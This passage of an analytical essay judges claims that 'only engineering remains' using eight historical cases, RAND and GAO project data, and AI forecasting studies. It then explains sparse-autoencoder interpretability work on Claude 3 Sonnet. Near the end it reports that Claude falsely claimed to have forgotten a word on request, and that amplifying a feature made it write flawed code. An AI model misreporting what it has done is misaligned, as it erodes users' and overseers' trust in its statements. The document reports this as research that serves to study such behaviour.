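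Mistakes also take much longer to show up in cancer research. Los Alamos learned from a measurement that its plutonium bomb design would fail, and reorganized within weeks. A trial that measures five-year survival takes more than five years, so a program that started in 1972 could have finished hardly any such trials before the 1976 bicentennial.

These checks gave reason to doubt the date and the promise of a cure, but not necessarily to oppose the spending. The Senate panel's own report recommended grants for fields where knowledge was "not sufficiently mature for coordinated programs", and Thompson defends the Act as a long-term investment in science. A planner could reasonably have supported the Act for those reasons while telling the public that nobody knew when a cure would come.

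## What success rate the cases and larger datasets suggest

The eight scored cases give a rough success rate for claims that "only engineering remains," and it depends on how strictly each claim is judged. Because eight cases are so few, it helps to compare the result with larger records of engineering projects that were not chosen for their fame.

### The count

Several fields had more than one claim. The table uses the earliest forecast scored in each field to prevent cherry-picking.

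| Case and claim | Aim eventually reached | Reached without new science | All three tests passed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power: Bhabha, 1955 | No | No | No | Failed |
| Genome sequencing: the planners, 1987–88 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Machine translation: Dostert, 1954 | Yes | No | No | Held in part |
| Self-driving cars: Brin, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Protein structure: Zhang and Skolnick, 2005 | Yes | No | No | Held in part |
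| Atomic bomb: Los Alamos, 1943 | Yes | No | No | Held in part |
| Moon landing: Low's group, 1961 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Cancer: Farber and the advertisement, 1969 | No | No | No | Failed |
| **Total** | **6 of 8** | **3 of 8** | **3 of 8** | |

Most of the aims were eventually reached, but fewer than half were reached with the science available when the claim was made. The last two counts match partly by coincidence, because they don't include all the same cases. Fusion ignition at Livermore, for example, needed no new science but came later than forecast.

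The count of three depends on some debatable choices. Musk's 2015 forecast fits the definition of an engineering-only claim better than Brin's, and counting it instead would lower the total to two. Taking the strictest view of the genome, the self-driving cars and the Moon landing could lower it to zero. A more generous count could reach five by counting only the uranium bomb and replacing Zhang and Skolnick's forecast with the 2020 announcement about AlphaFold.

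### What eight cases can establish

Suppose that every engineering-only claim has the same unknown chance *p* of passing all three tests. The probability of seeing *k* successes in *n* cases is then proportional to

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If every value of *p* between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, which statisticians call a uniform prior, the average value of *p* after seeing the cases is

estimate = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

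This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Three successes in eight cases then give an estimate of 4/10, or 0.40, with a 95 percent chance that *p* lies between about 0.14 and 0.70. Under the easier standard, that somebody eventually reaches the aim, six successes in eight cases give 0.70, with an interval from 0.40 to 0.93.

The intervals are wide because small samples vary widely. If only one claim in five held in the long run, a set of eight would still include three or more successes about 20 percent of the time. If three in five held, a set of eight would include three or fewer about 17 percent of the time. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points would take roughly 90 cases.

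Even the interval from 0.14 to 0.70 is too narrow, because the formula treats the eight cases as independent random draws and their verdicts as certain. The verdicts depend on the judge, and the severe and generous judges would start from estimates of 0.10 and 0.60. The cases also influenced one another or shared causes. The cancer campaigners modeled their promise on the bomb and the Moon landing, and trained neural networks account for much of what happened in translation, cars and proteins.

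Fame is a larger source of bias, because people remember spectacular failures and triumphs, and nobody knows which they remember better. Three successes and five failures on record would imply a true success rate of about 55 percent if failures were twice as likely as successes to become famous, but about 23 percent if successes were twice as likely.

Routine successes mostly go unrecorded. A company has no reason to publicize a slightly larger version of a working plant, and historians don't write about a technical paper's claim that only scale-up remains if the scale-up goes well. Any collection of well-known claims therefore understates the success rate of engineering in general, though it may not understate that of the bold public claims people most want to check.

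Leaving out undecided claims has the opposite effect. Suppose a hundred teams each promise a result in ten years, and half succeed on schedule while the other half never do. If a claim counts as a failure only after twice the stated time, a count in year fifteen would show fifty successes and no failures. Fusion alone has four undecided claims.

### RAND's chemical plants

The best remedy is to start from a list of projects and see how they turned out. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) did this in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, a study by the research organization RAND for the US Department of Energy, which wanted to know how far to trust cost estimates for synthetic fuel plants. Too few such plants existed, so they collected data on 44 chemical, oil and mineral plants in the United States and Canada. Most used some technology that was new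 at commercial scale, and a few were standard plants for comparison.

The 34 participating companies chose the plants themselves but were told not to pick any just because its costs or performance had been unusual. They supplied about 400 facts on each plant. Merrow and his colleagues then compared 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants with their final costs. They corrected for inflation, changes in planned output, new regulations, strikes and bad weather to avoid blaming estimators for bad luck.

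| When the company made the estimate | Number of estimates | Average estimate as a share of final cost | Typical range (one standard deviation) | Range the industry expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During research | 7 | 49% | 27–72% | 60–140% |
| Second stage | 18 | 62% | 40–85% | 70–130% |
| Third stage | 30 | 78% | 63–92% | 80–120% |
| Fourth stage | 27 | 83% | 71–95% | 90–110% |
| Engineering complete | 24 | 93% | 85–101% | 95–105% |

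Plants cost about twice their earliest estimates. Outside events, including the inflation and regulation that companies often blamed, explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall in the estimates. Most of the rest came from equipment or materials that engineers found they needed once they worked out the details, such as an extra unit to remove impurities or a costlier metal to resist corrosion.

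Merrow and colleagues also measured the output of 43 of the plants in the second six months after startup. The plants averaged 72 percent of their designed output, and 22 of them missed the usual minimum goal of 85 percent. About ten produced less than half their designed output, and most of the companies that permanently lowered their expectations for such plants reported losing money on them. The nine plants with no new process steps averaged 94 percent of designed output, compared with 66 percent for the others.

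Four facts that a company could know early on accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in output:

output (%) = 85.8 − 9.7N + 0.33B − 4.1W − 17.9S

*N* is the number of process steps never used commercially before. *B* is the percentage of the equations for heat and material flows that engineers could base on data from earlier plants instead of theory. *W* rates how difficult the waste is to handle, on a scale from 0 to 5, and *S* is 1 for a plant that processes mainly solids and 0 otherwise. For a plant that processes liquids, with two new steps, half its equations based on data from earlier plants and a waste rating of 2, the formula gives 75 percent. With four new steps it gives 55 percent, and if that plant processes mainly solids instead, 37 percent. The formula was fitted to 43 plants and will be less accurate for new ones, so these figures are only a guide.

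The RAND data measure engineering risk much better than the eight cases do, because they include plants that worked well but are unknown outside the industry. About half of the plants reached their output goal within a year. But all of them were built, so the data exclude projects abandoned for lack of a working principle. The companies may also have held back their worst plants, and Merrow and colleagues dropped cases in which managers had ordered estimators to lower a figure. Both omissions would make the record look better than it was.

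### Weapons programs

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has assessed major weapons programs every year since 2003. It checks whether each program had mature technology when development began. GAO counts technology as mature if every critical technology has worked in a realistic environment, which is level 7 on the nine-level readiness scale, though it accepts level 6 for satellites. A claim that only engineering remains usually implies level 3 or 4.

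GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) covered 62 programs, chosen for their high cost, their stage of development and the interest of Congress. Only 16 percent had mature technology at the start. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) more carefully compared 17 programs that had finished development and started production. It used a lower standard of maturity, technology readiness level 6, and tested whether the average results of programs that met it and those that didn't differed by more than chance would explain.

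| Measure | Mature technology at the start | Immature technology at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2007: growth in development cost, larger programs counting for more | 2.6% | 32.3% |
| 2007: the same, all programs counting equally | 7% | 56% |
| 2007: average delay | Under 1 month | Over 20 months |
| 2007: growth in cost per weapon, larger programs counting for more | Under 1% | 30% |
| 2007: the same, all programs counting equally | 21% | 31% |
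| 2019: change in cost | −5.4% | +24.0% |
| 2019: growth in time to deliver | 21.5% | 42.8% |

The advantage of mature technology appears in every row, but its size depends on how programs are weighted. For the cost of each weapon, the gap shrinks from about 30 percentage points to 10 when small programs count as much as large ones. The mature group in 2007 can't have had more than about ten programs, so one or two large ones may have determined the weighted figures. GAO warned that its sample of 17 was small. In its 2018 analysis, finishing 90 percent of the design drawings before the main design review had seemed to help, but in 2019 it no longer made a significant difference.

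Maturity may not be the cause. A program that starts with proven technology is probably less ambitious in other ways, and would have stayed closer to its budget anyway. Katz (2018), in a dissertation, noted a lack of evidence that the Defense Department's own guidance on maturity affects cost and schedule. That may be partly because the guidance sets a lower standard than GAO's.

The most useful figure for estimating a base rate comes from GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* report on successful programs, which found that 21 percent of the programs in the 2008 portfolio appeared stable and on track with their original cost and schedule goals. That standard makes no allowance for ordinary delay. In another assessment, GAO found that the time needed to deliver a first capability had grown by an average of 30 percent since the programs began. Most programs would presumably finish within twice the stated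 time, as would the average immature program in the 2019 comparison. Among the eight cases, most of the forecasts that missed their dates were off by far more than that, which suggests that they ran into something other than the usual delays.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examined a fast track for prototypes and equipment that the armed forces can have ready within five years. Of 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology, in some cases at level 3 or 4. Eight of those 18 were still on the track, and seven of the eight had not brought their technology to maturity. The F-15EX fighter entered with mature technology and reached full production within five years, while a project to put new engines on the B-52 bomber is now expected to take 14 years to provide its first capability.

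Like RAND, GAO measures how far real projects depart from a written budget and schedule, which most of the eight claimants never had. Its figures are less informative about outright failure. A canceled program can look like a saving, so GAO's 2026 list of the largest cost changes leaves out two canceled programs, the Army's M-10 Booker combat vehicle and a frigate that the Navy cut from 20 ships to two.

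### Forecasts about AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 forecasts of when AI will match human abilities. These forecasts bear mainly on the test of time, because a forecaster can name a date without believing that the science is finished. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala also found that experts' forecasts contradicted each other and looked the same as non-experts' forecasts and past forecasts that had failed.

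The comparison with non-experts contained a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, explained that one of the groups had combined experts who gave no reasons with non-experts who relied on experts. When AI Impacts sorted an edited version of the data by profession, the groups looked fairly different. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports that Armstrong then reanalyzed the data and found that people working on human-level AI were optimistic, much like futurists, but that nearly every group still favored dates 10 to 25 years away.

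That habit is suspicious, since the predicted wait should shrink as the date approaches. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that many forecasts must be wrong, because they differ from one another by a century or so. It also notes that old and new forecasts have similar distributions, but treats this as only weak evidence that forecasters ignore new information. Many of the forecasts can't be scored yet, since one made in 2012 for 15 to 25 years ahead can't be checked until its date arrives between 2027 and 2037.

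Famous forecasts give a misleading picture here too. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a later paper by Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports general overconfidence among experts, but it examined only five well-known cases. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the history for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016, placed the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973 and thought that later writers had exaggerated it. The best-known forecasts from that period gave dates that were too early. But a 1970s survey covered about ten times as many people as made those forecasts, and most of the computer scientists in it did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

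Forecasters can also be too cautious. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored some of the predictions from its 2022 tournament. Both AI specialists and forecasters with excellent records had underestimated progress on several AI tests. They had expected AI to take years longer than it did to reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Past AI forecasts are therefore a good reason to distrust precise dates, but not to assume that every date is too early.

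### Flyvbjerg's method and the choice of class

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large construction projects, turned this kind of evidence into a planning method. He built on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had noticed that planners picture the steps of their own project and neglect how similar ones turned out. Flyvbjerg's method has three steps:

1. Find a reference class of past projects similar to the new one.
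2. Work out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution, and adjust for its particular features only where there is good evidence.

Suppose a company still researching a new chemical process expects its first plant to cost $100 million. In the RAND data, estimates made at that stage averaged 49 percent of the final cost, with a typical range of 27 to 72 percent. Even without knowing what will go wrong, the company can divide its estimate by these figures to get a central forecast of about $204 million and a range of $139 million to $370 million.

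The standard objection is that the answer depends on the choice of class, so somebody who knows the answers for different classes can pick the most convenient one. The English logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that anything we try to predict has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. For example, a company might claim that only engineering remains before its pilotless cargo plane can enter service. If the class is vehicles, the cases are self-driving cars and the Moon landing. Both claims held, so the formula gives (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 0.75. If the class is machines that rely on trained networks, the cases are translation, self-driving cars and proteins. One claim in three held, so the formula gives 0.40.

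Flyvbjerg replies that a reference class should be large enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough for its members to be comparable, and that a planner should choose the class before looking at the result. Planners who reject the method still face the problem, because they too compare their project with something, usually a success they admire.

The better reply is that data can show which properties matter. Merrow and colleagues found no relationship between a plant's output and its size, cost or year of completion, but a strong one with the number of new steps. A useful class would therefore group plants by their number of new steps, not their size. This method needs dozens of projects and records of what people knew at the outset, which nobody has compiled for engineering-only claims. With eight cases, Venn's objection still mostly holds, so it makes sense to try several classes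 and report how far the answers disagree.

### A defensible range

A reasonable starting estimate is that between one in five and one in two public forecasts that only engineering remains will pass all three tests. The eight cases give 40 percent, or 30 percent if Musk's forecast replaces Brin's. The 21 percent of weapons programs that kept to their original goals suggest the lower end, and the 49 percent of RAND plants that reached their output goal suggest the upper end. These figures measure different things, so their rough agreement is partly luck. The range is a judgment, not a statistical interval, and the true rate could easily lie outside it.

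The range applies to forecasts, not announcements of finished results, and success means reaching the aim the claimants originally stated, not a smaller one they adopted later. It also assumes that somebody has shown the method working on a small scale. Bhabha and Farber had no such method for what they promised, so a claim like theirs deserves a lower estimate. If the claim has no date, the range can be used as the chance of reaching the aim without new science, since that count was also three in eight.

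Someone who only wants to know whether the aim will ever be reached can start from a higher probability, about 0.70. But that includes success after any length of time, and machine translation took about half a century.

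## Which signs separated claims that held from claims that failed

Starting from odds of between one in five and one in two, somebody judging a particular claim still needs reasons to move up or down. Seven questions cover most of what supporters and skeptics argued about in the eight cases:

1. **Has a small but complete version worked?** It should do the whole job on a smaller problem, and its builders should not have picked the problem to suit it.
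2. **Does a theory predict performance at full scale?**
3. **Did earlier increases in scale reveal new phenomena?**
4. **Does success depend on average or worst-case performance?** A translation with one bad sentence is still useful, but one bad decision by a car can kill somebody.
5. **Can outsiders measure the finish line?**
6. **Has the aim become narrower since the claim?**
7. **What does the claimant gain if people believe the claim?**

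The table gives the answers for the forecast counted in each field. Except in the column on narrowing, they reflect what a well-informed person could have known at the time. "Untested" means nobody had yet increased the scale, and a question mark means reasonable judges could disagree.

| Case | Small version | Theory | Surprises with scale | Depends on | Measurable | Narrowed | Gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
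| Genome | Yes | Yes | No | Average | Yes | No? | Large | Held |
| Self-driving cars | Yes? | No | Yes | Worst case | Yes | No? | Large | Held |
| Moon landing | No | Yes | Yes? | Worst case | Yes | No | Large | Held |
| Atomic bomb | No | Yes? | Untested | Worst case | Yes | No | Small | Held in part |
| Protein structure | No | No | Yes? | Average | Yes | No | Small | Held in part |
| Machine translation | No | No | Untested | Average | No? | Yes? | Large | Held in part |
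| Fusion power | No | No | Untested | Worst case | Yes | Yes | Large | Failed |
| Cancer | No? | No | Untested | Worst case | Yes | Yes | Large | Failed |

### Working versions and theories

All three claims that held were backed by either a small working version or a theory that predicted performance at full scale, and the genome planners had both. Brin had cars that drove themselves but no way to calculate how safe they would become. Low's group could calculate a flight to the Moon before anyone had flown in space. Of the other five claims, only the one at Los Alamos had either kind of support, and its theory lacked a measurement of plutonium made in a reactor.

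Research on technology maturity supports asking whether a working version existed. For GAO's *Best Practices* (1999), managers at six companies and on five weapons programs rated how ready 23 technologies had been when they went into a product. Programs whose key technologies started at readiness levels 6 to 8 were meeting their targets. Weapons programs that accepted level 5 or lower had large overruns. One anti-armor weapon, with key technologies at levels 2 and 3, cost 88 percent more than planned. GAO chose the companies for their success, and the managers gave their ratings after they knew how the products had turned out, which weakens this evidence.

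The evidence on theory is more mixed. In RAND's study of chemical plants, the share of heat and material equations based on data from earlier plants instead of theory had a correlation of 0.76 with output, the strongest among the eight measures of new technology that Merrow and colleagues tried. In plants that process solids, 26 percent of these equations came from earlier data and output averaged 49 percent of the designed level, compared with 69 and 84 percent in other plants. They suspected that theory was much more primitive for solids than for liquids and gases.

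A good theory also makes small-scale work more useful. Pisano (1994), in *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning*, compared 23 projects to develop drug manufacturing processes. For traditional chemical drugs, where the theory is deep, projects that emphasized laboratory experiments more finished sooner. For biotechnology drugs, where production was closer to an art, doing so didn't seem to save time. A working small-scale version is therefore better evidence about the full-scale one when people understand how the two are related.

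### The simulations at the National Ignition Facility

In 2009 a careful outsider would have said the National Ignition Facility (NIF) had a theory. Its simulations predicted that fusion would release up to 100 times as much energy as the laser delivered, according to Science News' *Ignition Failed*, and its leaders guaranteed ignition by September 2012.

Crandall (2012), in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign*, reported to the Department of Energy that the laser had worked extremely well but the targets had not behaved as the simulations predicted. To match the measurements, researchers had to adjust the X-ray energy in their model by up to 60 percent. The fuel had to implode at 370 kilometers per second, but above 300, material from the capsule mixed into it and the yield dropped sharply. The designers had assumed the laser could burn the capsule's shell down to 0.28 milligrams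 before mixing became a problem, but the problem began at 0.40 milligrams.

These results show that the question about theory is too easy a test. Low's group relied on laws that engineers had already tested on real rockets, while NIF's programs extrapolated to conditions that no laboratory had produced. A better question is whether the theory has correctly predicted new results close to the conditions the project needs.

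Livermore came closer to this standard in 2022. Its researchers used machine learning to correct their simulations with data from earlier shots. Days before the successful December shot, their model gave it a 50.2 percent chance of passing breakeven, compared with 17.3 percent for the August 2021 design, according to the laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*. A physicist on the team said "one good prediction doesn't validate a model".

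### AlphaFold's success without a theory

AlphaFold predicted protein structures even though nobody had a complete theory of folding. Its designers built some physics and geometry into the network but few hand-written rules. For example, it places hydrogen bonds well without a formula for scoring them, as *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* explains.

It is debatable whether the network learned a theory on its own. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) presents evidence that it learned an approximate energy function. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) compared AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs with experiments on the routes that proteins take as they fold. The programs captured some information about the routes, but a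 trivial method based on features such as chain length did better. Both findings could be right, because a program may identify a stable shape without being able to predict how the chain reaches it.

AlphaFold's developers could manage without a theory because full-scale tests were easy. They could compare a prediction for a whole protein with a measured structure, and they had a large archive of structures to train the model on. NASA couldn't rehearse thousands of Moon landings, so it depended on calculation. A theory therefore matters most when full-scale trials are rare, expensive or dangerous.

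AlphaFold is also less of an exception than it seems. The forecast in the table is Zhang and Skolnick's from 2005, which failed the test on new science because the field needed a new method. The lack of a theory was a fair reason to doubt that forecast, but it was wrong to conclude that the aim was out of reach.

### Scale, worst cases and the number of new parts

In four of the eight cases, nobody had yet increased the scale, so it was unknown whether doing so would produce surprises. None of those four claims held. Where a field had already scaled up, surprises didn't rule out success. Both larger rocket engines and longer road tests had produced surprises.

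Growing in steps probably helped the genome project. According to Cook-Deegan, molecular biologists traditionally chose a next problem about ten times larger than the last. Maynard Olson, a member of the National Research Council's committee, wanted to support projects that promised a three- to tenfold improvement in size, speed, cost or accuracy. The planners faced a 20,000-fold increase in 1988, which takes between four and five tenfold steps, or nine threefold ones. Each step is a chance to discover a problem before paying for the next. The cancer campaigners, by contrast, proposed to go from childhood leukemia to every cancer in one program.

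Whether a claim depended on worst-case or average performance was a poor predictor of whether it held. Two of the five claims that depended on the worst case held, as did one of the three that depended on the average. This distinction is more useful for predicting where a project will get stuck, as self-driving cars did on closed freeway lanes.

In RAND's data on chemical plants, the number of new steps predicted a plant's output better than the share of its steps that were new (correlations of −0.67 and −0.51). Merrow and colleagues explain that the steps form a chain, so one failure can stop the whole plant. If each new step has a 90 percent chance of working, four will all work with a probability of 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, whether the plant has five steps or fifty. Once the researchers accounted for the number of new steps, neither the total number of steps nor the plant's size made a difference.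 So large scale may be less of a danger in itself than the untried parts that often come with it.

### Motives and who checked the claim

Nearly all the claimants had something to gain, so motive didn't separate the claims that held from those that failed. The genome project's promoters had at least as much at stake as the advocates of fusion. Cook-Deegan found from memos that two Department of Energy officials, Charles DeLisi and David Smith, set out to give the department's laboratories a new mission. A senator from New Mexico, home to two of the laboratories, worried about their future and asked, "What happens if peace breaks out?" Walter Gilbert, the project's most prominent champion, planned to start his own company to sequence the genome.

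The genome plan got a serious review from people with other interests. Bruce Alberts, who chaired the National Research Council's committee, had published an editorial against large targeted projects in biology, and several members were known skeptics. Gilbert resigned from the committee when he announced his company, which made agreement easier because his advocacy had been provoking a backlash. The skeptics supported the project after the committee redefined it to begin with maps and better technology.

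The Department of Energy's own advisers were a weaker check because they first discussed the project's costs in February 1987, about six weeks after the department had agreed on a multiyear budget with the White House. An endorsement counts for more if the reviewers could have stopped the project. GAO found, for example, that Ford's team for a new Jaguar could refuse technologies it didn't want, and had turned down a night-vision system at readiness level 8 for missing its cost target.

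### What people could have known at the time

As soon as someone claims that only engineering remains, anyone can ask whether a working version exists, what the worst cases are, what would count as finishing, and what motives lie behind the claim. It is harder to judge whether the theory is adequate, because people may think it is and learn otherwise only from experiments, as happened at the National Ignition Facility (NIF). Surprises at larger scales can serve as a warning only after someone has worked at those scales.

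In the table, the aim narrowed in both claims that failed and in none that held. Much of this match is automatic, because keeping the same aim is one of the three tests behind the verdicts. Narrowing shows up only after the claim is made, but a funder deciding whether to continue can still treat it as a warning.

A measurable finish line is also more useful during a project than at the start. At least seven of the eight cases had one, so having one didn't distinguish the claims that held from those that failed. At NIF, however, measuring progress toward it revealed trouble before the deadline. Physicists there used a score that combined a shot's yield with how tightly it compressed the fuel. With ten months left, the best score was a tenth of what ignition required, and yields were at most 20 percent of what the adjusted simulations predicted, according to Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone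 remains elusive with 10 months to go*. The score was still a tenth of the requirement when Crandall's reviewers met in May 2012, and they considered ignition that year highly unlikely.

In weapons programs, a similar warning sign is that interim milestones slip but the final date stays the same. In 2026 GAO found several such programs and concluded that the average delivery time, already more than 12 years, would probably rise.

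Hindsight may have influenced even the answers about what people could have known at the time. The table counts the 2007 Urban Challenge as a small complete version of city driving, although the course had no pedestrians. It doesn't count the Georgetown program as a small complete version of translation, because the program had no questions or negatives to translate. One possible defense is that DARPA designed the driving course, while Dostert's team picked its own sentences. But a judge who didn't know how the two fields turned out might have answered differently.

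### Seven signs for eight cases

With seven signs and only eight cases, a close fit is weak evidence that the signs would work on other cases. For example, the rule that a claim holds if it has a small working version or a theory gives the right answer in seven of the eight cases, and in all eight if one judges the theory at Los Alamos too incomplete to count.

That record is much less impressive than it sounds. If each question has a yes-or-no answer that can count for or against a claim, there are 14 rules that use one question and 168 that join two with "and" or "or". If coin tosses had decided the eight verdicts, any one of these rules would have a 9 in 256 chance of getting at least seven right. The average number of rules that did so would be

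182 × 9/256 ≈ 6.4

A search for a good rule would therefore usually find one even if none of the signs had any predictive value. A weighted score would be worse, because it would have eight adjustable numbers, seven weights and a cutoff, to fit only eight verdicts. Merrow and colleagues fitted only five numbers to 43 plants, and they still advised companies to refit the formula to their own past projects before relying on it. The observation that claims held only in fields that had already grown in steps is even less reliable, because it was made by looking at the finished table.

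Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarizes three rules that Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed in 2008 for when technology can solve a social problem. The technology must embody most of the link between cause and effect, people must be able to judge its results by clear criteria, and research should improve a technical core that already works. Sarewitz and Nelson said vaccines meet the rules and methods of teaching children to read don't. The rule about a working core is close to the question about a small complete version, but this agreement is only weak support because Sarewitz and Nelson also knew how their examples had turned out.

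A fair test would need new cases. Researchers could collect every engineering-only claim, however obscure, from a fixed set of journals and years. One group would answer the questions about each claim using only documents written before it, without knowing the outcome. A second group would score the outcomes without seeing those answers. The researchers would choose their rule in advance, leave out the question about narrowing, and check whether the rule predicts outcomes better than giving every claim the same probability.

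Such a test is feasible. If 60 percent of claims with a working version or a theory hold, and 20 percent of the others do, about 45 claims split evenly between the groups would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The test could start with the undecided fusion claims. The doubled deadlines for SPARC and Helion run out in 2029 and 2033, so anyone can write down the answers now, before the results are known.

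## The 2023 claim that interpreting AI had become an engineering problem

In October 2023, Anthropic claimed that interpreting AI had become an engineering problem. Its researchers had broken up the internal activity of a very small language model into parts that people could mostly understand. After three more years of research, how well the claim has held up depends on whether the aim is a full account of a large model or only tools that help make one safer.

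### What a neuron computes

A language model turns each word or piece of a word, called a token, into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers to compute a probability for every possible next token. Many of the layers consist of neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight set during training, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. This arithmetic is easy to follow, but it doesn't show what the neuron contributes to the model's answers.

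To find out what a neuron does, researchers looked for texts or images that made it active, but the results were often baffling. Anthropic describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In a well-known image network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

### Superposition

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for something a person can name. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but the model has a use for three features:

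- Korean text activates the first neuron only.
- Web requests activate the second neuron only.
- Citations activate both, adding 0.6 to the first and 0.8 to the second for each unit of strength.

The first neuron now responds to both Korean text and citations, which are unrelated. If the two neurons have activities of 3 and 4, the text could contain citations at strength 5, or Korean at strength 3 and a web request at strength 4. But if each feature appears independently in one text in a thousand, Korean and web requests occur together in only one in a million, so citations are about a thousand times more likely. Overlapping features therefore cause little confusion as long as each one is rare.

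Anthropic's researchers first tried to train models that had no superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, explain why this didn't give them neurons with one job each. Imagine four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token, and a single neuron that can only be on or off. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and guesses among the other three:

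loss = ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two:

loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training therefore favors a neuron that represents two features, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues left the model unchanged and used a second network after training to separate the features in its activity.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The second network is a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the activity of a layer as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, as follows:

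1. Researchers run the model on a great deal of text and record the activity of the layer's neurons at each token.
2. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, calculates an activation for every feature in the dictionary. Like a neuron, it takes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero.
3. The second half, the decoder, holds a direction for each feature, which is a list with one number per neuron. It multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds the results to rebuild the original activity.
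4. Training adjusts the weights and directions to make the loss as small as possible.
5. People, or another language model, look at the texts that activate each feature and try to name it.

If *x* is the real activity, *x̂* the rebuilt version and *f₁*, *f₂* and so on the activations, the loss is

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error, summed over the neurons. The second is a penalty that pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets its weight. All directions have length one, because otherwise training could nearly eliminate the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

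With the three features above, activities of 3 and 4, and λ = 0.1, some possible answers compare like this:

| Activations | Rebuilt activity | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Korean 3, web requests 4 | 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Citations 5 | 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Citations 4.95 | 2.97 and 3.96 | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

Two of the answers rebuild the activity perfectly, and the one with fewer features has the lower penalty. But a slightly wrong answer has the lowest loss, because it reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error, an effect researchers call shrinkage.

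### What Anthropic found and claimed

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a model with a single layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion recordings of its activity. They tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and studied one with 4,096 most closely. One of its features responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in this way. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a nearly identical feature.

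The researchers had chosen that example because it was easy to check, so they also scored a wider sample. One of them rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. A score above 8 meant that a feature or neuron was quite easy to interpret. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and a 0 meant that the rater couldn't even guess what the neuron stood for.

Bricken and colleagues tested how much of the layer they had captured by replacing its real activity with the autoencoder's version and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. Its performance fell by 21 percent as much as it would have if the layer had been deleted, so the 4,096 features recovered 79 percent of the layer's contribution. A run with 131,072 features recovered 94.5 percent. They advised treating these numbers with considerable caution, since each further gain would probably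 need many more features than the last.

Anthropic made its claim about engineering and science when it announced this paper. The sentence began "For the first time, we feel that", so it was a judgment rather than a finding. Chris Olah, a co-author, wrote the same day that the problem was now "primarily an engineering problem", though a hard one.

The optimism is understandable, because a fairly simple method had got past superposition, which had looked like a barrier. But in the paper, the researchers described breaking a model into components as just the beginning of the work, and said that how much of the model their features explained was the question they were "least able to answer". They had also looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working and had not found a satisfactory one. The genome planners had already completed their task on a small scale by reading whole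 viral genomes, whereas the interpretability researchers had named the parts of the only layer in a one-layer model and had not yet explained how the parts of a larger model work together.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's team made scaling up its main priority, and the method did work on a larger model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) reported results from Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. The team trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activity halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token.

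Some of the features were surprisingly abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another responded to security flaws in computer code, and when the researchers set it to five times its highest natural value, Claude wrote code with such a flaw. Claude can't forget a word on request, but it claimed to have done so when the researchers asked. When they turned up a feature for openness and honesty, it gave an accurate answer instead.

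This looks like what we would expect if only engineering remained, but the same paper also contains the best reasons to doubt it. The rebuilt activity accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the real activity, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65 percent of the 34 million features were dead, meaning that they never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens. That left roughly 12 million working features.

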